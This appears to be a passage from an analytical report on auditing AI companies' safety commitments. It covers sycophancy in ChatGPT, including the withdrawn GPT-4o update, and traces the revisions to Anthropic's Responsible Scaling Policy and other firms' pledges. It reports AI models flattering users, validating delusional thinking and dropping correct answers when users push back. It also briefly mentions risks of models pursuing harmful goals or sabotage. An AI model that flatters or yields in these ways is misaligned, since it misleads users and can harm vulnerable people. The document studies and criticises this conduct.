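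These are stated intentions after a single conversation, so the effect on actual visits could be smaller. The experiments also had no neutral version, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one. In that study, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and said which they would most like to continue with. The flattering AI received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

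In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the flattering AI felt increasingly understood by it. The appeal of flattery therefore lasted at least three weeks, longer than many A/B tests run. These users were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

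Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to an already flattering chatbot, and their participants slightly disliked the change. Cheng and colleagues compared a model about as flattering as commercial ones with a disapproving one. All three results are consistent with people preferring a chatbot that takes their side to one that is neutral or critical, but disliking excessive praise. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the point where more flattery makes them less appealing. That point may also vary by subject, because their participants mostly made economic decisions and the other two teams studied personal problems.

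If the curve does have this shape, a company could cut a good deal of excessive flattery and benefit commercially, but it would lose out by making its chatbot readily tell users they are wrong. The main drawback of going that far would be losing users. The change itself may be technically easy, since Stanford reports that making a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" was enough to make it more critical.

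### The update that won its tests

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which some staff found strange at a company that had judged its products by how impressive the research was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

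That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

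For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The honest answer scores higher until the weight on users' ratings passes one third, and then training starts to favour flattery, even if nobody intended it. An engineer who raised the weight from 10% to 20% would see that the honest answer still scored higher, and might not expect a second, slightly larger increase to reverse the outcome.

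OpenAI tested several candidate versions on some of its users. One that staff called HH stood out because people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH "felt off" and was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

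OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions did not outweigh the good results and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. It described GG as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

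In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A few days later, it promised to let problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. According to Reuters, OpenAI did shelve a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after disappointing alignment tests.

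### A less agreeable default, and pressure to soften it

In the months after the withdrawal, evidence grew that ChatGPT's flattery could do serious harm. The New York Times identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, so the cases do not show how often flattery causes a crisis, but they gave OpenAI moral and legal reasons to act.

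In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored paying users' access to GPT-4o.

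OpenAI added safeguards that autumn, and the pressure on the company grew. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better, and in an addendum to the model's safety report it introduced tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to its board members (Georgetown Law, 2025). By November the company faced five lawsuits over deaths.

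Meanwhile, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose personalities such as "friendly" or "quirky", and adults would be able to have erotic conversations.

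The plan for erotic conversations reversed a decision OpenAI had made in 2021, when it banned developers from using its models for adult content. In 2020 its staff had worried that some users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, were becoming dependent on their chatbots. The two companies then parted ways. At the time of the ban, OpenAI had no consumer chatbot whose number of daily users it needed to increase.

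OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then, and their feedback had shaped the personality of its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of ChatGPT's replies. Developers could still build products on GPT-4o, and OpenAI was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults.

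In mid-March, an update to GPT-5.3 reduced what OpenAI called "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*. This phrasing included hooks that invite another message, such as "You'll never believe…". Like flattery, these hooks could increase engagement.

### What each decision reveals

The table classifies these decisions by the direction of OpenAI's incentives and by what each shows about w, OpenAI's willingness to pay to prevent harm.

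| Decision | What profit alone favoured | Evidence about w |
|---|---|---|
| Launch HH despite testers' doubts | Launching, because more people returned daily | Suggests a low w, or that managers doubted the harm |
| Withdraw HH | Withdrawing, because of public ridicule | Almost none |
| Return to GG instead of an older version | Returning to GG, because of its better abilities | Suggests a low w |
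| Make GPT-5 the default | Unclear: better abilities and less legal risk, but a colder tone | Some evidence of a positive w |
| Restore GPT-4o for subscribers | Restoring it, because paying users complained | Suggests a limit on w |
| Keep GPT-5 as the default after Code Orange | Probably a more agreeable default, apart from the lawsuits | The best evidence of a positive w |
| Add warmer personalities and plan erotic chat | Both, because they could attract users | Suggests a limit on w |
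| Retire GPT-4o | Retiring it, because few people used it | Almost none |
| Reduce teaser phrases | Unclear without test results | Potentially useful |

The launch of HH is weaker evidence of OpenAI's values than it might seem. Managers had to weigh good test scores against testers' sense of a harm that the company had not measured. They may have cared about flattery but thought it would do little harm. The choice of GG is harder to excuse this way, because by then everyone at the company knew that flattery was a problem. Still, they had little time, and the lost abilities would also have mattered to users who relied on ChatGPT for science or programming.

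GPT-5 is the most important case and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI launched a less validating default in a competitive market, and some users disliked it enough to demand the old one back. But GPT-5 was also more capable, so managers may have expected it to attract more users than it lost. Press reports and the risk of lawsuits also gave even a company with w equal to zero some reason to make the change.

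Events after October are therefore better evidence than the launch. By then managers believed that the safer model was putting users off, and they wanted rapid growth. They could have made GPT-4o the default again but didn't, though they did make the newer models warmer in response to people who missed it. That did not necessarily weaken the safeguard. A model can be kind while telling users that they are wrong, and Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not significantly change how far flattery affected people's judgement of their own conduct. The safeguard survived if GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 changed only the tone, but OpenAI gave part of it up if those models also endorsed users' actions more often.

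An A/B test comparing GPT-5's default with a more validating version would help estimate w. Suppose a company with 400 million daily users finds that a candid default reduces that number by 1%, or 4 million. If each daily user brings in $25 a year, the company loses $100 million a year. If the candid default prevents 5,000 serious crises a year, keeping it implies a w of at least $20,000 per crisis. But if it also saves the company an expected $60 million a year in lawsuits, the net loss is $40 million and the minimum falls to $8,000. OpenAI's product managers and lawyers probably have estimates of the lost revenue and the legal savings, and an auditor should ask for them.

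The restoration of GPT-4o puts a loose upper bound on w. OpenAI said that subscribers needed time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Both reasons are plausible, and the less validating model remained the default for everyone else. Restricting GPT-4o to subscribers also reduced the number of people exposed to it. But the people who most wanted it probably included some of those most attached to it, and a subscription fee doesn't protect them.

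GPT-4o's usage was low by the time OpenAI retired it, partly because the company had changed the default model, limited GPT-4o to subscribers and built some of its warmth into newer models. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, the 0.1% still using GPT-4o would be 800,000 people. If, say, 5% of all users subscribed, those people would be 2% of subscribers. Losing them would still be a small loss for a company that no longer had to maintain the model or defend it in new lawsuits. Retiring GPT-4o the previous August, and refusing to bring it back, would have been much stronger evidence about whether OpenAI would reduce flattery when doing so hurt its business.

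### The case for "healthy engagement"

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company wants to help users reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". On this account, ChatGPT can flatter users less and still gain regular users, so a target for daily users does not conflict with the safeguard.

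Some evidence supports this. A person who returns each morning for help with a spreadsheet counts towards the 5% goal without any flattery. Counting returns is also better than counting hours, which would reward ChatGPT for prolonging a conversation it could have finished in one reply. Slanted advice can also be useful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after consulting the ordinary chatbot, although 82% of the experts they surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

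Protecting the most vulnerable users may also drive few people away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if all of them left, the company would lose less than 0.25% of its users. They probably make up a larger share of daily users, but the loss would still be small compared with a 5% goal. Intervening in obvious crises also reduces legal risk, so this part of the safeguard has a good chance of lasting.

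General candour is more exposed to commercial pressure, because it affects everyone who asks whether they were right to shout at a friend or leave a job. The company's measure is known to have failed here. HH raised daily returns to ChatGPT, but the company later admitted that launching it was "the wrong call". Returns could rise because people found ChatGPT more useful or because they found it more flattering. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need another measure, such as asking people some weeks later whether they were glad they had followed its advice.

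OpenAI also had reason to be cautious about heavy use. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may simply use it more, so this does not prove that heavy use is harmful. But an auditor should still ask which users any growth comes from. Growth among people who use ChatGPT for work supports OpenAI's account much better than growth among those who already confide in it for hours.

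### Whether current models flatter less

In OpenAI's own targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In the company's early data from real use, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, repeated these figures in October 2026 when it described OpenAI's growing effort to stop ChatGPT telling users what they want to hear. But the figures are for the original GPT-5, which OpenAI had retired from ChatGPT that February, so they cannot show whether the improvement survived Code Orange and the warmer models that followed.

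OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers related problems. It states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age, and reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of emotional reliance among teenagers. These tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so they do not measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. A model could also pass them and still flatter an adult by calling an unfair decision wise.

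Independent measurements are less encouraging, though few of them isolate ChatGPT. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend in sycophancy since 2024 across 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, but a single company could have improved while the average stayed flat. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the chatbot in the study's main experiment, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Because the chatbot's score averages those two models, we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.2 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

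A slightly different kind of test measures whether a model gives up a correct answer when someone argues with it. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models abandoned a significant share of correct answers about climate change, mostly at the first objection. The report does not give results for each model. Illingworth then held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ChatGPT stopped correcting him once he claimed to be a scientist. This result could be chance, because he held only one conversation for each combination of three tools, three false claims and three kinds of pressure.

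According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), University of Cincinnati researchers got chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods by pushing back several times, but the university says AI companies have made substantial changes since that study.

The rate of sycophancy varies with the topic of conversation. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, so a single average would hide the problem in the areas where Cheng and colleagues found harm. Anthropic's 9% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 6% because the two companies used different conversations and definitions.

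Results may also depend on how researchers access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) sent the same prompts to four models, including ChatGPT-5.3, through their public apps and the interface that developers use, and reported different levels of sycophancy between the two. Most large studies use the developers' interface because it is easier to automate. Their results may not describe what ordinary users see, especially since the app can add memories of earlier conversations, which OpenAI says sometimes make flattery worse.

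An auditor should therefore test the app itself, using the same personal dilemmas and factual disagreements every month. Some conversations should be long, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in them. *SPINE* (2026) offers a test of sycophancy under sustained pressure. The auditor should also test free and paid accounts separately, because a subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages a day as for a hundred, while a free user who sees advertisements brings in more money by staying longer. If OpenAI's restraint depends on its incentives, flattery should rise more on free accounts with advertisements than on paid accounts without them. OpenAI measured free and paid users separately when it launched GPT-5, so it should be able to do so again.

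## Reading AI safety pledges for exceptions and revisions

OpenAI could make ChatGPT more or less flattering without breaking any detailed written rule. The leading developers have put more in writing about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Their safety frameworks are published policies that name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will have ready by the time a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

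A safety framework records what a company says it will do when safety becomes expensive. Its revisions show whether the company still made the same pledges as that time approached.

### How to read a framework

An auditor can begin by separating duties from aims. A duty is something the company says it will do, in terms clear enough for an outsider to tell if it fails. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a duty when it says "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". Anthropic also says it will "work toward" regular outside review of those reports, which is an aim, because a company that tries and fails has still kept its word. Forecasts are easier to mistake for duties than aims are. Anthropic "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risks from AI, but falling behind would not break a promise.

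Exception clauses tend to be in footnotes, appendices and definitions. For each one, the auditor notes what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, whether anyone outside the company has to agree, and whether the company must announce when it uses the clause. The power to amend the policy is usually the broadest exception.

The auditor then compares versions line by line, checking whether each old duty is still a duty, has become an aim, now depends on some condition, or has been removed. A company's own summary of changes is a useful start. Anthropic (2026) also publishes marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the versions that changed the most. The auditor checks thresholds as carefully as duties, because a company can leave a duty unchanged but raise the capability level that triggers it.

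Finally, the auditor compares the date of each revision with when the duty would start to burden the company. A company that weakens a duty years before it could matter may have found a mistake in it. If the company does so in the month the duty falls due, avoiding the burden is a more likely reason. Revisions are hardest to judge when the duty has not yet burdened the company but the company can foresee that it will.

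### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Each level required protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic's ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them, it would pause development or delay release.

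Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Few voluntary commitments include anything like this. A company with money set aside loses less by pausing, so it is more likely to keep its promise.

The exception was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help with the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out treating ordinary competitors' dangerous models as a reason to relax protections on its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

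### How the exception widened

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But according to Williams and Freund, this version also broadened the exception. The wider wording appears in a footnote to version 2.2 (2025), which says Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate, but it no longer had to consult a government first.

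An exception like this becomes more likely to apply as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance in a given year of passing a threshold without adequate safeguards. With four independent rivals, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and with eight it is 57%. Real rivals are not independent, and if their frameworks contain the same exception, one company's lapse could release all the others.

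In October 2024 Anthropic reported four minor breaches of its own policy, including finishing a set of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The explanation is plausible, and disclosing such small lapses counts in Anthropic's favour, but the company still responded to a missed deadline partly by relaxing it.

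The next two revisions came just before ASL-3 took effect in May 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state.

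The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* justifies the change on the grounds that ASL-3 was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with weapons, and that the few employees able to steal a model would hardly affect that risk. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some staff had thought the goal was to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. His account and the date of the change suggest that the difficulty of meeting that goal influenced the decision, even if the official reason is also sound.

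### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Version 1.0, 2023 | Version 2.2, 2025 | Version 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause development or delay release | Use interim measures, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | No general duty to pause |
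| A rival lacks safeguards | No excuse outside an extreme emergency | May justify lower safeguards | Stricter safeguards are only recommendations in most cases |
| Theft of weights by states | Make it significantly expensive at ASL-3 | Protect against it at the highest AI research threshold | Recommend protection to the whole industry |
| Who approves an exception | The board, with governments consulted | The board, after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board and the trust, if rivals' risks are a major part of the case |

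The trust is an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The last row is an improvement on version 2.2, because Anthropic now needs the trust's approval when it argues that its model adds little to the danger from other models.

Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to write a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Anthropic therefore dropped the requirement when it was close to applying, but had already done much of the work needed to meet it.

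Some deletions came without an explanation. Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the list of risks, and Williams and Freund could only guess why.

The existing ASL-3 protections stayed in place. They include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security against theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic says it will maintain these protections or stronger ones whatever its competitors do.

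It also added risk reports and a roadmap. A risk report must explain the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It covers public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must get an outside review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could greatly speed up AI research, and the public version omits important information. The roadmap sets out safety goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will publicly grade itself against them.

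Three more promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If all rivals with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. And if one rival adopts a better safeguard at a manageable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

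The old exception and the new promise to match rivals seem to depend on much the same fact, whether every rival is being careful. They differ when that fact is unknown, for example because one rival keeps the quality of its safeguards secret. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's own requirements stayed in force unless it concluded that the rival posed a serious risk. Under version 3.0, the promise to match rivals does not apply until Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are, so the change of default could matter more than the change of principle.

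The pause had not cost Anthropic anything by February 2026, but its leaders could estimate what it might cost. Karnofsky writes that they saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds for much stricter security within two years. He had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, traces wider staff discussion to January 2025, so the change was probably not a sudden reaction to one product launch. This timeline is consistent with Anthropic having found a flaw in its policy, but also with its having seen an expensive obligation approaching.

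### Four more revisions by July

On 2 April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where no promise requires it. This is an aim, so Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still comply with the policy.

In the same version, Anthropic clarified what counts as AI dramatically accelerating AI research. Version 3.0 had referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers wondered whether doubling researchers' productivity would count. Anthropic said it would not, because the measure was the pace of progress itself. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace means making two years' gain in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Under the new text, the threshold is also crossed if models replace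 all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Version 3.4, dated 8 July, changed the test again. Suppose progress last year was ninefold. This year, a chip shortage would have cut it to threefold, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. That is two years of threefold progress in one (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the pace. This would have met the main numerical condition in version 3.1, but it doesn't cross the threshold in version 3.4 because the overall pace is steady. Anthropic says that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might simply continue.

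That is a reasonable argument, but the change also raises the threshold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 tie this threshold to the definition of a "highly capable" model, which determines when outside review is required and when Anthropic must delay because it has a lead. A reader who checked only whether those duties were still in the policy would miss the change.

The other revisions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 3.2, in April, let the trust request outside reviews and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it leaves something out of a public risk report. But it also reduced the number of staff who must receive the complete report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic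 cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for this change. Version 3.0 had relied on employees to object if the public version was misleading. A group of 200 can still do that, provided the company does not choose people who are likely to keep quiet.

### Testing Anthropic's reasons

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic says it made the change because rivals might not follow its example. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

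In the earlier model of a company's choice, this is a claim about H, the harm a safeguard prevents. If a rival will release an equally dangerous AI model anyway, a pause may prevent almost no harm, so even a company with a very high w, the amount it would give up to prevent harm, would refuse to pause. Dropping the promise would then reveal little about w. But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so the argument rests on a forecast. A better test would come if Anthropic took a clear lead, because it could no longer point to a rival. Even then, it could argue that a lead of a few months was not "clear evidence" that competitors were far behind.

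The second reason Anthropic (2026) gave in announcing the new version was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. This ambiguity explains why Anthropic found it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own duties, because the old policy already covered uncertainty. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, and in May 2025 it did. Anthropic could still follow the duties, although ambiguity made them apply earlier and made them more burdensome.

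The third reason was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls the top security level, SL5, "currently not possible". However, the ASL-4 standard that Anthropic had named as a minimum corresponds to SL4, one level lower. In version 2.2, Anthropic had also described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky makes a stronger case. He sees no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's products almost as severely. If he is right, Anthropic would have had to make enormous sacrifices, but that does not mean the task was impossible.

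Karnofsky also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive measures or a pause, so staff had a reason not to declare it. A company that only has to report the danger has less reason to play it down. This is an advantage, although reporting a danger honestly does not reduce the danger. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in defending the company, but he also reports some things that weaken its case.

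One of them is that the strict requirements worked. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for weapons without something like the original policy. That work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, including those that ran the product and handled customers' complaints. It is uncertain whether voluntary goals can produce the same effort. By April, Anthropic had met two of its voluntary goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention, but both probably cost much less than delaying a model.

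### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that it did, and that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replies that the policy did state the conditions clearly, and that he had not claimed they would never change.

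Karnofsky defends the policy by saying that it always allowed revisions and had an exception in case rivals were careless. METR, the research group that helped develop the idea, had recommended such an exception in 2023. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Thomas goes further and says that the company's statements in 2023 and 2024 showed poor judgement.

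The first version supports the critics, because it ruled out rivals' models as an excuse and stated the pause in bold type. By October 2024, the promise was conditional, but the condition was in a footnote that many readers missed. Version 3.0 went further than the footnote, since Anthropic can now be the first to reach a dangerous threshold without having promised to stop. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn.

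Williams and Freund, who work at the AI governance research centre GovAI but give their own opinion in the article, take a more favourable view. They write that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little danger even when they added a lot. They therefore prefer honesty about limits to a promise nobody would keep. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise.

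They still see drawbacks. Pausing development would have shown credibly that the danger was serious, and other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also list undemanding commitments that Anthropic could have accepted, such as minimum spending or staffing for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before it releases a very capable model. Rivals' behaviour is a poor explanation for leaving these out.

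For an auditor, these readings lead to different estimates:

- If Anthropic is right about its rivals, the revision is weak evidence about its values, and the auditor should look for safeguards that prevent harm whatever rivals do.
- If it broke a promise to avoid a cost, the auditor should expect its other promises to weaken as they become expensive, including the new ones.
- If the pause was never likely, little protection has gone, but earlier audits that relied on it were too optimistic.

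Suppose an auditor starts with a 30% chance that a company's safeguards would survive a loss of profit. Among companies whose safeguards would survive, the auditor expects 50% to revise such a promise before it applies, compared with 80% of the others. Seeing the revision lowers the auditor's odds from 3:7 to 1.5:5.6, or a probability of about 21%. The drop is modest because even a conscientious company might have revised this promise.

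On any of these readings, an auditor should not count on a long unilateral pause. The ASL-3 protections are more likely to last. Anthropic kept them through the rewrite, but it describes their cost to the company as reasonable, so their survival does not yet show that it would accept a large loss. The policy also benefited Anthropic from the start. Critics say it helped the company recruit staff who cared about safety and answer demands for regulation before the policy's most expensive duty applied. A purely commercial company could have adopted the policy in 2023 for those benefits and revised it in 2026.

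### How other developers changed their pledges

OpenAI added a similar exception when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The trigger is narrower than the one in Anthropic's 2024 exception because the rival must already have released the system. However, OpenAI still decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

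An earlier pledge by OpenAI shows why an auditor should check what a promised percentage is measured against. In July 2023 the company promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, it would equal only 2% of the new total. OpenAI seems not to have provided even that much. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, OpenAI disbanded the team, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised share. Unlike Anthropic's pause, this pledge required the company to give something up immediately, because every chip the team used was unavailable for products and other research.

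Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer, at over six years. In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI. By then, defence work had become more attractive to technology companies. The pledge was easiest to keep while staff opposition was strong and military demand for AI was limited.

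The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases because of what competitors might do. They also relaxed earlier bans on military uses, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which brought it into conflict with the Pentagon.

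Google DeepMind and Meta broadened their frameworks but weakened their duties to stop, as Anthropic did. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, models with harmful goals and the use of models inside the company. Meta described risks in more detail and added provisions on loss of control. An auditor who counted topics or pages would record progress at both companies, but might not if they looked for the power to halt a release. The index recommends that Google DeepMind reverse its retreat on pausing, and says it is unclear who there can stop a release independently of senior executives. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety.

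### What the grades in the Summer 2026 index can show

For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Until 3 June, it collected public documents, test results and companies' answers to a survey, so its evidence predates version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F. They chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

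Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers. Google DeepMind stayed near the top. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last. No company received more than a C− for existential safety, which covers threats to humanity's survival, and most received a D or lower.

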